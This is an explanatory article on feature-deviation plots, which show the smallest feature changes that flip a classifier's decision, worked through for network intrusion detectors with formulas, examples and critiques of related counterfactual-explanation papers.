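# Feature-deviation plots: reading what a trained classifier treats as suspicious

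## What a feature-deviation plot is

A feature-deviation plot is a bar chart used to explain why a trained classifier put an input in one class rather than another. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "normal" and "attack", by a rule learned from examples. To make the plot, an analyst takes an input that the classifier flagged or got wrong, searches for the smallest change to it that alters its classification, and draws a bar for each measured property of the input. The length of each bar shows how much that property had to change.

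The plot comes from computer security. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018) trained two classifiers, a linear one and a neural network, to recognise attacks in records of network traffic. Both wrongly flagged some harmless connections as denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a machine with traffic so that ordinary users cannot reach it. These connections had all lasted zero seconds, and the search had to raise their duration before the classifier labelled them normal. Marino and colleagues concluded that the model "considers connections with zero duration suspicious".

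A sentence like this is useful to anyone who maintains such a detector, because it puts the classifier's arithmetic in terms that a security analyst can check against experience. But it is not clear from the chart alone exactly what the sentence is true of.

"Feature-deviation plot" is a description, not an established term. Marino and colleagues gave their charts no fixed name and mostly called each one an explanation in the captions.

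### The detector and its mistakes

The detector works on a table in which each row, called a record, describes one connection. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for a 1999 contest, defines a connection as a series of data packets with a definite start and end, passing between two network addresses under some protocol. Marino and colleagues used a dataset derived from the contest data. Each column is a feature, meaning one measured property of the connection. For example, "duration" is the connection's length in seconds, "count" is the number of connections to the same host in the previous two seconds, and "logged_in" is 1 if somebody logged in successfully and 0 otherwise.

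Every record also carries a label with its true class. MIT Lincoln Labs could supply these labels because it had staged the attacks over nine weeks on a network that imitated a US Air Force base. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree as closely as possible with the labels in its training data, and engineers then measure its accuracy on separate test records. In the 1999 contest, seven weeks of traffic gave about five million training records, and two further weeks gave about two million test records. To make the test harder, the organisers included 14 types of attack that were missing from the training data, so a pattern that worked in training could fail on the test records.

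For each record, a classifier of this kind computes a score for every class, here an estimated probability, and chooses the class with the highest score. A connection might score 0.40 for normal, 0.55 for denial of service and 0.05 for probing (scanning a network for weak points), so the detector flags it as a denial-of-service attack. If the connection's features change slightly, the scores shift slightly too, and once the score for normal exceeds the score for denial of service, the classification switches. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. One could draw it as a line on paper if there were only two features, but with several dozen it is a surface that nobody can look at, which is much of the reason for wanting another kind of chart.

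A detector raises a false alarm when it classifies benign activity as malicious, and it misses an attack when it classifies malicious activity as benign. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists these errors under *False Positive* and *False Negative*. Marino and colleagues drew plots for both kinds of error.

### Original input, modified input and deviation

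The original input, x0, is the real record to be explained. The search starts from x0 and looks for the modified input, x̂, which is the nearest version of the record that the classifier puts in the target class. For a misclassified record, the target class is the true class, so the modified version of a false alarm has to be classified as "normal" and that of a missed attack as "attack". The modified input is synthetic and lies just across the decision boundary from x0.

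The deviation of a feature is its original value minus its modified value:

deviation = x0 − x̂

A positive deviation means that the original value was higher than the modified one, and a negative deviation means that it was lower. The zero-second connections therefore have a negative bar for duration, even though the search made them longer. It is safer to read a bar as a description of the original record, because its sign is easily mistaken for the direction in which the search moved the feature. A negative bar means "low" and a positive bar means "high", compared with the nearest input that the classifier puts in the target class. Marino and colleagues read their bars this way when they listed low duration among the reasons for the false alarms.

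Seconds, counts and yes-or-no values do not share a scale, so the results of a search that compared them directly would depend on the choice of units. Marino and colleagues therefore first standardised each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean). Suppose, with invented numbers, that connections in the training data last 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 500 seconds. A connection of zero seconds has a standardised duration of (0 − 100)/500 = −0.2. If the search lengthens it to 50 seconds, the modified value is −0.1 and the deviation is −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. The mean cancels in the subtraction, so dividing the difference in seconds by the standard deviation gives the same result, (0 − 50)/500 = −0.1. A bar of length 0.1 therefore represents a tenth of a standard deviation,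 which is 50 seconds in this example but may be a trivial amount for another feature.

An analyst can draw the plot for a single record or for a group. For groups, Marino and colleagues averaged each feature's deviations, so each bar summarised many connections.

### Where the plot comes from

The search for small changes comes from research on how to fool classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and picked a different label for each. They then looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network assign the chosen label to x + r, with every pixel kept inside its permitted range. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were so slight that a person could hardly see them. In one series, a network classified all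 of the altered pictures as an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such altered inputs adversarial examples. The same search can be applied to a connection record, with the true class as the target instead of a wrong label, to produce a modified input.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the best-known statement of the idea that such a change could explain a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a paper on law and automated decisions, they proposed telling people what would have had to differ for a computer to decide otherwise. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation in their sense lists the actual values of some variables, gives alternative values, and states the result the classifier would have returned with everything else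 unchanged. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The method was attractive because the applicant does not need to know how the model works inside, and a large network has millions of internal numbers that no layperson could follow. Wachter and colleagues knew the research on adversarial examples and called the smallest change that alters an image's classification "a counterfactual by a different name", although the two traditions differ over how realistic the altered input has to be.

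They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The target was a predicted score equal to the average. For one student with an above-average prediction, the search lowered the exam score from 39.0 to 34.0, a deviation of +5.0. For another with a below-average prediction, it raised the exam score from 28.0 to 33.5, a deviation of −5.5, and changed the recorded race from black to white.

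Wachter and colleagues took the change of race as evidence that the prediction depended on race. They declined to conclude that race was irrelevant for the white students, whose race the search had left unchanged. A counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on, so an unchanged feature may still have mattered. A missing bar in a feature-deviation plot is therefore weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

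The result also depended on how the search measured distance. The figures above come from a measure that favours changing few features and adjusts for how much each one varies. With plain squared differences, the first student's exam score hardly moved (from 39.0 to 38.4), and the grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 instead. Plots of the two results would have their long bars on different features, even though the student and the network were the same.

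A similar idea has since appeared in European law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) issued a press release, *Automated credit assessment*, about a mobile telephone operator that had refused an Austrian customer a contract of €10 a month. The court stated that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Marino and colleagues reached a similar method from the security side and do not cite Wachter and colleagues. They began with a general formula for designing an attack on a classifier, which maximises the crafted input's effect minus the chance that the defender notices it. They reversed the formula's purpose by making the desired effect the correction of a mistake and replacing the chance of being noticed with the distance between the modified input and the original. For intrusion detection, they added a chart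 that shows the differences feature by feature so that a reader can put them into words. The method does not require changing the classifier, but it must be possible to calculate how the classifier's error changes as the features change.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, describe the 2018 paper as the earliest related attempt to use counterfactual explanations in that field. They object that it offers analysts nothing they can readily act on and that it works only for records already known to be misclassified. The second objection is fair for the method as published, which uses the true class as the target class, because the true class of a new alert is not yet known. But the search does not require the target to be the true class, so an analyst can set "normal" as the target for any flagged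 connection, whether or not it was flagged correctly.

### What one bar can be taken to mean

Suppose that a false alarm has a long negative bar for duration. A reader can take the bar as support for any of these claims:

- The detector's output responds to duration. This is a claim about the model: if the duration of a connection changes and its other features stay fixed, the class scores change. Checking it requires the detector and some inputs, but no knowledge of what real attacks look like.
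- Duration differs between attacks and normal connections. This is a claim about the data, and one can check it by comparing labelled records without running any classifier.
- The detector flagged this connection because it lasted zero seconds. This is a claim about one record, and it implies that the detector would have passed the same connection if its duration alone had been suitably longer.

"The detector finds zero duration suspicious" can carry all of these meanings, which are easy to confuse even though one can be true when another is false. For example, a detector's output may respond to a feature that has much the same values in both classes, and it may ignore a feature that separates the classes well. Wachter and colleagues made the same point about beliefs in general, using the example of a man who trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he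 would not trust her" may accurately describe the believer, but it is no evidence about Capricorns.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu found a gap of this kind in practice when they derived filtering rules for one type of denial-of-service attack in two ways. When they compared the attack records with modified versions generated by a classifier-guided search, the rules used header length, protocol and certain control flags. When they compared the same attack with real harmless records from the training data, they got a single rule that used the average time between packets and the minimum packet length, neither of which appeared in the other rules.

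The claim about the single record can be false even when the claim about the model is true. A search may change many features of a connection at once, so the modified input shows only that the changes together were enough to alter the classification. Even if duration has the longest bar on the chart, changing it alone might not have stopped the detector from flagging the connection.

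## Computing the smallest change that alters the classification

The bars on the chart come out of a search, and an analyst has to make several choices before running it. The steps, in order, are these:

1. Choose the records to explain. Collecting misclassified records requires their true labels, whereas collecting flagged records requires only the detector's output.
2. Choose the target class: the true class of a misclassified record, or "normal" for an alert that nobody has investigated yet.
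3. Standardise the features.
4. Set the distance weights, which fix how much a change in each feature costs, and the bounds within which each feature may move.
5. Search for the cheapest change that puts the record in the target class.
6. Run the classifier on the modified input to confirm that the class has changed, and leave out any record for which the search failed.

Scaling and weighting may look like mere preparation, but they can decide which feature gets the longest bar.

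### The optimisation problem

Marino and colleagues state the task as a minimisation with conditions attached. The modified input is the x̂ that minimises

(x̂ − x0)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x0)

on condition that the classifier gives its highest probability to the target class and that every feature stays between its minimum and maximum in the training data.

Here x0 and x̂ are columns of numbers with one entry per feature, and the ᵀ turns a column into a row so that the product is a single number. Q is the matrix of distance weights. If Q has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, the expression is a weighted sum of squared changes, and a change in a feature with a weight of 4 counts four times as much as the same change in a feature with a weight of 1. Entries off the diagonal raise or lower the total when two features change together. Q must also be symmetric and positive definite, which guarantees that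 any change gives a distance greater than zero. Marino and colleagues give no values for Q, but equal weights seem most likely because they standardised the features.

The bounds are there to keep the modified input within the range of the real data. They do this one feature at a time, so they rule out a negative duration but allow an unlikely combination, such as a connection of zero seconds that transfers gigabytes. (Some later searches, among them several that Galwaduge and Samarabandu compared on intrusion data, try to keep the whole record realistic.)

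Bounds can also determine the sign of a bar before the search begins. The search cannot shorten a connection that lasted zero seconds, because no training record has a negative duration. The connection's duration bar can therefore only be negative or missing, whatever the detector has learned. This applies to the zero-second false alarms that Marino and colleagues explained. We can learn about their detectors from the fact that duration moved and from how far it moved compared with other features, but not from the direction.

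### Turning the class condition into a penalty

Deep-learning software usually minimises a quantity by following its gradient, which is the rate at which the quantity changes as each input changes. It has no direct way to enforce a condition such as "normal must have the highest probability". Marino and colleagues therefore kept the bounds but moved the class condition into the quantity to minimise:

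α · I(x̂, ŷ) · H(ŷ, p(y | x̂)) + (x̂ − x0)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x0)

The target class is ŷ. H is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The scale factor α sets the weight of the class term relative to the distance term. The indicator I is 1 while the classifier puts x̂ in any other class and 0 once it puts x̂ in the target class.

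The search starts at x0, where the distance is zero and the class term is active. The gradient of the class term moves the features in directions that raise the probability of the target class, with the largest changes in the features to which the classifier is most sensitive. The distance term pulls the record back towards x0. When the classification changes, the indicator removes the class term, leaving only the distance term. If the optimiser kept running, the record would move back across the boundary, the class term would become active again, and the record would hover near the boundary. Marino and colleagues describe the indicator as a way to stop the modifications when the classification changes.

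The modified input is therefore a borderline case. A connection that scored 0.40 for normal, 0.55 for denial of service and 0.05 for probing might end at 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05. The bars compare the record with a connection that only just passes as normal, although Marino and colleagues write that they show how far the record deviates from "what the model considers as the target class", which suggests a comparison with a typical normal connection. If normal connections typically have a count half a standard deviation below the mean, but the boundary lies slightly above the mean, the search stops slightly above the mean.

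*Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026), a paper on showing people how to reverse automated decisions, criticises the usual formulation for treating every point beyond the boundary as equally good. A small disturbance to the record or a change to the model can undo a result close to the boundary. The paper therefore requires the search to meet a minimum level of confidence. An analyst could do the same for a detector by requiring, for example, a probability of at least 0.9 for normal. The bars would be longer and would measure the distance to a record that the detector confidently classifies as normal.

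### Categories and yes-or-no features

A gradient search treats every feature as continuous, which makes no sense for a network protocol or for whether somebody logged in. Wachter and colleagues ran their search on the law students, whose race was recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black, and it returned race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Restricting race to the range from 0 to 1 would have removed the negative values but not the fractions.

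Marino and colleagues dealt with this by rounding the features inside the indicator. If the search has raised "logged_in" from 0 to 0.3, the indicator rounds it back to 0 before checking the class, so the class term stays on. The push continues until logged_in passes 0.5 and rounds to 1, or until other features have changed enough to alter the classification without it. The rounding has to use the feature's original units, since the standardised values of a yes-or-no feature are generally not whole numbers. Rounding makes the indicator jump, but this is harmless because the optimiser never uses the indicator's gradient. However, the gradient of the class term still comes from the unrounded record, so the push reflects how the classifier responds to a logged_in value of 0.3, which did not occur in its training data.

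Marino and colleagues used the rounding only for a separate chart that included categories, so a bar for logged_in in their main charts can represent a fractional value.

A feature with many possible values, such as the type of network service, is usually split into one column per value, with exactly one column set to 1 and the rest to 0. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) points out that a search over these columns can produce nonsense, such as setting them all to 1, and adds constraints that force the columns to be whole numbers and sum to 1. *GradCFA* (2026), another gradient search, instead penalizes sums other than 1, but two columns at 0.5 would avoid the penalty. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the nearer result. This is the simplest method for one yes-or-no feature, but ten such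 features would need 1,024 runs.

The rule that the search ends at the boundary also holds less reliably for whole-number features. Russell notes that switching a category can move the record past the boundary rather than just to it.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can solve the problem by hand, and the solution shows exactly what the bars contain. Suppose that the detector computes an attack score

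f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one coefficient per feature and b is a constant, and that it flags a record when the score is above zero. The decision boundary is then the set of records with f(x) = 0. Let δ = x̂ − x0 be the change that the search makes, which is the deviation with its sign reversed. Without bounds, the task is to minimise δᵀQδ on condition that the change brings the score down to zero, which means that w·δ = −f(x0).

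At the cheapest point on the boundary, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, 2Qδ, has to be parallel to w. If it were not, one could slide along the boundary to a cheaper point. So δ = kQ⁻¹w for some number k. Putting this into the condition gives k = −f(x0) / (wᵀQ⁻¹w), and therefore

δ = −f(x0) Q⁻¹w / (wᵀQ⁻¹w)

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the version with equal weights, in which the record moves straight towards the boundary along w. When Q is diagonal, the length of each bar is proportional to the feature's coefficient in the model divided by the distance weight the analyst gave it.

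Only f(x0) in this formula depends on the record. Every flagged connection therefore has the same pattern of bars, scaled by its score, and an average over a thousand false alarms has that pattern too. Missed attacks have negative scores, so their chart is the false-alarm chart turned upside down. With equal weights, the bars in both charts are proportional to w, which the analyst could plot directly without choosing records or running a search.

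Bounds break this uniformity because records start at different distances from them, and a third class can break it too. The detectors that Marino and colleagues trained distinguished normal traffic from denial of service and from probing, so the score for normal had to exceed two other scores. The direction of the smallest change depends on which of those two equals the normal score where the record ends, or on both if all three are equal there.

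The neural network that Marino and colleagues trained used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, but its coefficients differ between regions. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) prove in *DASH*, a paper on a fast search for counterfactuals, that a step computed from the local coefficients lands exactly on the boundary if the step stays inside one region. Two records in different regions can have different patterns of bars, so for a network the average does depend on which records the analyst puts in the group.

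### One record, four charts

An invented detector has three standardised features: count, duration and error rate. Its coefficients are w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0, so high counts and high error rates raise the attack score and long durations lower it. A connection with x0 = (1.2, −0.2, 0.4) has a score of 2.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.8, and the detector flags it. The table gives the smallest change under four settings of the search. The bars on the chart would have the opposite signs to the changes in the table.

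| Setting of the search | Count | Duration | Error rate | Longest bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, equal weights | −1.07 | +0.53 | −0.27 | Count |
| Squared changes, weight of 4 on count | −0.62 | +1.24 | −0.62 | Duration |
| Squared changes, equal weights, count may fall by at most 0.6 | −0.60 | +1.28 | −0.64 | Duration |
| Sum of absolute changes, equal weights | −1.40 | 0 | 0 | Count (the only bar) |

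With equal weights, wᵀw is 5.25, and multiplying w by −2.8/5.25 gives the first row. With a weight of 4 on count, Q⁻¹w is (0.5, −1, 0.5) and wᵀQ⁻¹w is 2.25, so Q⁻¹w is multiplied by −2.8/2.25. If the analyst lets the count fall by at most 0.6, that lowers the score by 1.2, and duration and error rate must change in proportion to their coefficients to remove the other 1.6.

The sum of absolute changes gives a different result because it treats one large change the same as several small ones with the same total. Each unit of change in count removes 2 from the score, compared with 1 for duration and 0.5 for error rate, so the smallest sum comes from changing count alone, by 2.8/2 = 1.4. Pal and colleagues give the general rule for a linear region, which is to change only the feature with the largest coefficient.

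All four modified inputs score exactly zero on the same detector. Yet an analyst looking at the first chart would conclude that the detector flagged this connection mainly for its high count, while one looking at the second would blame its short duration. The fourth chart has no duration bar, although the attack score depends on duration.

The signs are more reliable than the lengths. Whenever a feature moves in this example, it moves in the same direction. This always holds for a linear classifier with a diagonal Q and no bounds, because dividing a coefficient by a positive weight cannot change its sign. Off-diagonal entries in Q can reverse a sign.

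Standardising is itself a choice of weights, since dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation and then squaring it is the same as weighting the squared raw change by one over the variance. If the analyst drops a few extreme records before computing the standard deviation of count, and this halves the standard deviation, the detector still treats raw traffic as before. But any given change in count now measures twice as many standard deviations, so its square is four times as large. With equal weights in the new units, the bars for count and duration are both 1.24.

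The effect is stronger for rare events. A yes-or-no feature that is true in half of all records has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it is a change of two standard deviations and adds 4 to the squared distance. If the feature is true in only 1% of records, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so flipping it is a change of about ten standard deviations and adds about 100. A search on standardised features will therefore seldom flip the rare feature, even if the detector relies on it heavily.

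Wachter and colleagues preferred to divide by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, because a few extreme records hardly affect it. But this measure is zero whenever more than half of the records share one value, so any change in that feature would count as an infinite distance. Russell had this problem with yes-or-no features and went back to using a multiple of the standard deviation for them.

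The effect is just as large on a trained network, as Wachter and colleagues showed with data on law students. For one student, using plain squared differences produced an impossible record, with the grade average raised from 2.7 to 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at about 4.

No choice of distance is neutral. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists about half a dozen common distances and reports that the choice significantly affects the results. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the analyst's distance may not match the similarity measure the model uses internally. The weights and bounds therefore belong next to the chart, because without them a reader cannot tell how much of the ranking comes from the detector.

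### Whether the search finds the smallest change

The example so far depends on the search succeeding. For a linear classifier with squared distances and bounds, standard solvers easily find the smallest change because the problem has a single lowest point. Russell shows that the problem is equally manageable with absolute changes. But an analyst who uses the penalty method can get a wrong answer even with a linear classifier.

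Suppose the three-feature detector turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, so that a score of 0 means a 50% probability of attack and a score of 2.8 means 94%. With equal weights and α = 1, the class term and the distance term balance at a score of 0.92, so the search stops there, although the record still has a 72% probability of being an attack. The resulting chart would look normal, but every bar would be about two-thirds of its proper length.

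Crossing the boundary would have lowered the penalised total, which the search is meant to minimise. The total is 1.93 where the search settles and 1.49 just across the boundary, where the class term vanishes. The gradient doesn't reflect that drop because it ignores the indicator. For this record, the search crosses only if α exceeds about 2.13. This threshold grows in proportion to the attack score, so a single α can work for some records in a group and fail for those the detector flagged most confidently. The procedure therefore ends by checking the class.

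Wachter and colleagues gradually raised the weight on their class term until the result was close enough to the target. Russell objects that a large weight creates a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, where optimisers are known to perform badly. Marino and colleagues' indicator removes one side of that valley, but a large α can still move the record far past the boundary in one step.

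With a neural network, the search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small move makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues started each search from several random points and kept the best result. *GradCFA* adds random noise to some features and resumes the search if the result is not good enough. Both methods improve the chance of finding the smallest change, but neither proves that no smaller change would have altered the classification.

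Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call a modified input a "strong" counterfactual if it is the nearest input with a different class, and a "weak" counterfactual if it merely has a different class. Only a strong counterfactual shows that no smaller change would have altered the classification. Günther and colleagues observe that practical algorithms search locally and so produce only weak ones.

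*CONFEX* (2025) describes an exact method that writes a linear classifier or a ReLU network as linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and gives them to a solver that is guaranteed to return the nearest change if there is one. The method can handle the types of model used in both 2018 intrusion detectors. However, Pal and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so in practice the computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

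They also measured how close faster searches come to the smallest change. They trained networks of 2 to 32 layers on four tables of personal data, about credit, income and criminal justice, and ran ten methods on 9,000 cases. A method that combines gradient steps with repeated halving of the distance found a valid change in 93.6% of cases, but came within 5% of the shortest change found by any of the ten methods in only 41.1%. Their own method came that close in 94.6% of cases. In the 3,448 cases where an exact solver finished in time, their method came within 1% of the true minimum 82.7% of the time.

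The developers of the winning method ran the comparison, and none of the tables contains network traffic. Still, the gap between 93.6% and 41.1% is a warning that a search can pass the class check almost every time and miss the nearest change in most cases.

When the search fails to find the smallest change, the effect on the plot depends on where the modified input lies. If it lies too far beyond the boundary, the analyst can move it back along the straight line toward x0 and stop just before the class reverts. This shortens all the bars by the same proportion and keeps their ranking. If the modified input lies on a distant part of the boundary, the longest bar may belong to the wrong feature, and shortening the bars will not correct this.

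As evidence that their search had worked, Marino and colleagues presented a map made with t-SNE, a technique that plots records with many features in two dimensions. The modified records lay on top of the originals, which suggests that the changes were small compared with the spread of the data, but the map cannot show that they were the smallest possible.

### An energy-based search

Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to escape local minima by borrowing from statistical physics. They assign an energy to every candidate change δ:

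E(δ) = ‖δ‖ + λR(δ) + μ|f(x0 + δ) − c|

The first term is the straight-line length of the change. R is a penalty on changes that are unrealistic or otherwise unwelcome, c is the output value at the classifier's threshold, and λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. A change has low energy if it is short and acceptable and brings the output close to c. In the version for networks of connected devices, R adds up the changes to security-critical features, each multiplied by a weight from experts or an automated ranking. The analyst's choices therefore affect this search, as they affect Q.

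Evangelatos and colleagues then give each change a probability proportional to exp(−βE), so low-energy changes are the most likely, and a larger β favours them more strongly. They minimise the "free energy", F = E − S/β, where the entropy S measures how widely the probability spreads over different changes. At each step the algorithm computes a gradient move and accepts it if F falls. If F rises by ΔF, it accepts the move with probability exp(−βΔF). This procedure, called simulated annealing, lets the search leave a shallow minimum and look for a deeper one. It stops when the classifier's output is within a small tolerance of c, so it too ends near the boundary.

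The paper defines the entropy term S as a total over all possible changes, so S has a single value for a given record and β. Subtracting the same number from every candidate's energy cannot make one candidate better than another, yet the algorithm treats S as varying from point to point. Under the paper's definition, any advantage over ordinary gradient descent must come from the uphill moves.

Evangelatos and colleagues tested the search on small problems. In a simulation with two features, the search moved down into a low-energy region and its gradient shrank for β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but it did not converge for values between 1 and 10. They then compared their search with a gradient-based one and with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single record. For this comparison they used one alert from a network of connected devices, with 12 features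 such as packet loss, port scans and firmware age.

Evangelatos and colleagues conclude that the energy-based method outperforms the other two and gives stable explanations. On the 12-feature alert, however, it varied the most from run to run, especially for firmware age, open ports and packet loss. LIME hardly varied, and the gradient search fell in between. They attribute the variation to several different changes being about equally small. That is plausible, but it means that two runs on the same alert could produce charts with different longest bars.

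The table of results lists the same feature values before and after the change, for all three methods. For example, packet loss is 12.3% in the original record and 12.3 ± 0.02 in the modified one, and firmware age is 350 days and then 350 ± 0.07. A reader could not use these figures to draw a feature-deviation plot or work out which change turned the alert into a normal record.

In a last test, Evangelatos and colleagues used a classifier whose only inputs were packet loss and processor usage. They criticize the gradient search because its results stayed closer to the original records. But the search is meant to find the smallest change, so staying close is a merit, provided that the class has changed.

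## Drawing the plot and putting it into words

Running the search on a group of records produces a table of deviations with one row per record and one column per feature. For a thousand false alarms and 30 features, the table holds 30,000 numbers, and a chart with 30 bars discards nearly all of them. The analyst's choices in drawing the chart determine which information is lost, so two correct charts of the same table can lead readers to different conclusions about the detector.

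### One record or an average

A chart of a single record shows every change the search made to it. But one false alarm may be unlike the others, and an analyst who picks a record because its chart is easy to explain can give a misleading picture of the detector.

Marino and colleagues plotted the average signed deviation for groups. This average works well when all the records need similar changes, as they do for a linear classifier with two classes and no bounds. With a neural network, some records may need opposite changes, which cancel out in the average.

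For example, an invented detector with two standardised features, bytes sent (b) and error rate (e), flags a connection when |b| + 0.2e − 1 is above zero. Unusually small and unusually large transfers both raise this score. (A neural network can compute |b| with two ReLU units.) Half of the false alarms have b = −2, the other half have b = +2, and all have e = 0.2. With equal distance weights, the smallest change that removes the flag lowers e by 0.2 and moves b by 1 towards zero, which means more bytes for the small transfers and fewer for the large ones.

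| What the bars show | Bytes sent | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation, all records | 0 | +0.2 |
| Mean absolute deviation, all records | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean deviation, small transfers | −1 | +0.2 |
| Mean deviation, large transfers | +1 | +0.2 |

The chart of mean deviations has a single bar, for error rate, although every record depends on bytes sent and the score is five times as sensitive to bytes sent as to error rate. A connection with the group's average values, b = 0 and e = 0.2, would not be a false alarm, because its score is −0.96 and the detector would pass it.

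Averaging the absolute deviations restores the missing bar but loses the direction, since the bar would look the same if every connection had to send more. It also accumulates small random errors from the search, which tend to cancel in a signed average. Both averages are worth computing. If they have the same size, no two records moved in opposite directions. If the signed average is much smaller, many did.

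A histogram of the deviations in bytes sent would have one spike at −1 and another at +1. It would also separate cases that neither average can distinguish, such as every record moving by 0.1 and one record in ten moving by 1, which both give a mean of 0.1. Splitting the records into subgroups shows which records need which change, if the analyst finds the right feature to split on.

Statisticians call this problem aggregation bias. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues studied it in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), looking at curves that show how a model's prediction varies with one feature. In one of their models, which predicts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days, and the average curve hides this. Drawing one curve per record shows that the records differ, but not which other feature is responsible.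 Herbinger and colleagues therefore split the data repeatedly, each time choosing the split that makes the responses within each part most alike. *Effector* (2024), a software package for such curves, scores how much each average hides and uses the score to decide whether to split the data. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) still lists aggregation bias among the known problems of these methods.

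An analyst could apply the same idea to deviations by looking for the split that most reduces their spread. With dozens of features to try, some split will look good by chance, so the one chosen should also reduce the spread on records not used to choose it.

Even with a linear classifier, the bars can cancel out if the analyst averages false alarms and missed attacks together, because the bars for the two groups point in opposite directions. The average could then be close to zero for every feature.

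If the search favours changing few features, one can also count how often each feature changed. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) does this for a model trained on three informative and three random features. The informative features had non-zero importance in 84%, 36% and 31% of the explanations, and the random ones in 3% to 7%. The random features appeared because the model had learned to use them. Such a count is of little use when the search penalises squared distance, because almost every feature then changes at least slightly.

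All of these summaries treat each feature separately, so they hide which changes occur together. If half of the records change only in count, by 1, and the other half only in duration, by 1, the chart of absolute averages has two bars of 0.5, even though no record changes in both features.

### Units and categories

The search needs a common scale, but the chart doesn't have to use it. Standardised bars fit on one axis but don't show how large a change is in seconds or counts. Bars in original units show this, but a change of 50 seconds would make a change of 0.3 in an error rate look tiny just because the numbers for seconds are larger. The simplest solution is to draw standardised bars and print the original and modified values beside them.

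A reader may still not realise from the plot how unusual a change is. If 90% of training connections last zero seconds, raising a duration from 0 to 50 seconds moves the connection past at least 90% of the data. Yet if the standard deviation is 500 seconds, the bar is only 0.1 long. In Marino and colleagues' study, every false alarm had started with a duration of exactly zero. Their separate chart of original and modified durations showed this, but the averaged bar could not.

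Categories need a different chart because you can't subtract one network protocol from another. Marino and colleagues drew histograms of the original and modified values side by side, and concluded that the search had changed the network service of almost every false alarm but left the protocol unchanged.

The two histograms can match even when the search has changed records. If 50 connections switch from TCP to UDP (two common protocols) and 50 others switch from UDP to TCP, the histograms are identical although the search changed 100 records. A table that counts the switches from each original value to each modified value would show these changes.

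### How far a feature moved and how much that changed the score

A long bar means that a feature changed a lot, but the change may have had little effect on the score. In the linear three-feature detector, each feature's contribution to the fall in the score is its coefficient times its change. With equal distance weights, count, duration and error rate contribute 76%, 19% and 5% of the fall, but their bars make up 57%, 29% and 14% of the total bar length. With a distance weight of 4 on count, duration's bar is twice as long as count's, but each feature contributes 44%.

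In a nonlinear model, the effect of one change can depend on which others the analyst has already made. Meulemeester and colleagues propose two ways to share out the change in score. The first, called Greedy, works as follows:

1. Start from the original record and try each change on its own.
2. Keep the change that raises the target class's score most, and record the increase as that feature's value.
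3. Try the remaining changes on the updated record, and continue until none is left.

The values add up to the difference in score between the original and the modified record. In an example from Meulemeester and colleagues, a model rejects a credit card application from a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200. The application scores 0.2 and needs 0.5 for approval. If the applicant were 28 and earned $4,000, it would score 0.95. (Their description of the chart gives the new salary as 1,400.) The salary change raises the score most on its own, but not to 0.5. It therefore accounts for less than 0.3 of the total increase of 0.75, or under 40%, and the age change accounts for more than 60%.

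The second method, CounterShapley, averages over every order in which one could make the changes. It takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. For K changes, the value of change i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |V|! (K − |V| − 1)! / K! ] · [ M(V with i) − M(V) ]

Here V is a set of changes made before i, |V| is the number of changes in it, and M(V) is the model's score for the original record after those changes. The sum covers every subset of the other changes, including the empty set. The factorial fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in V come before i.

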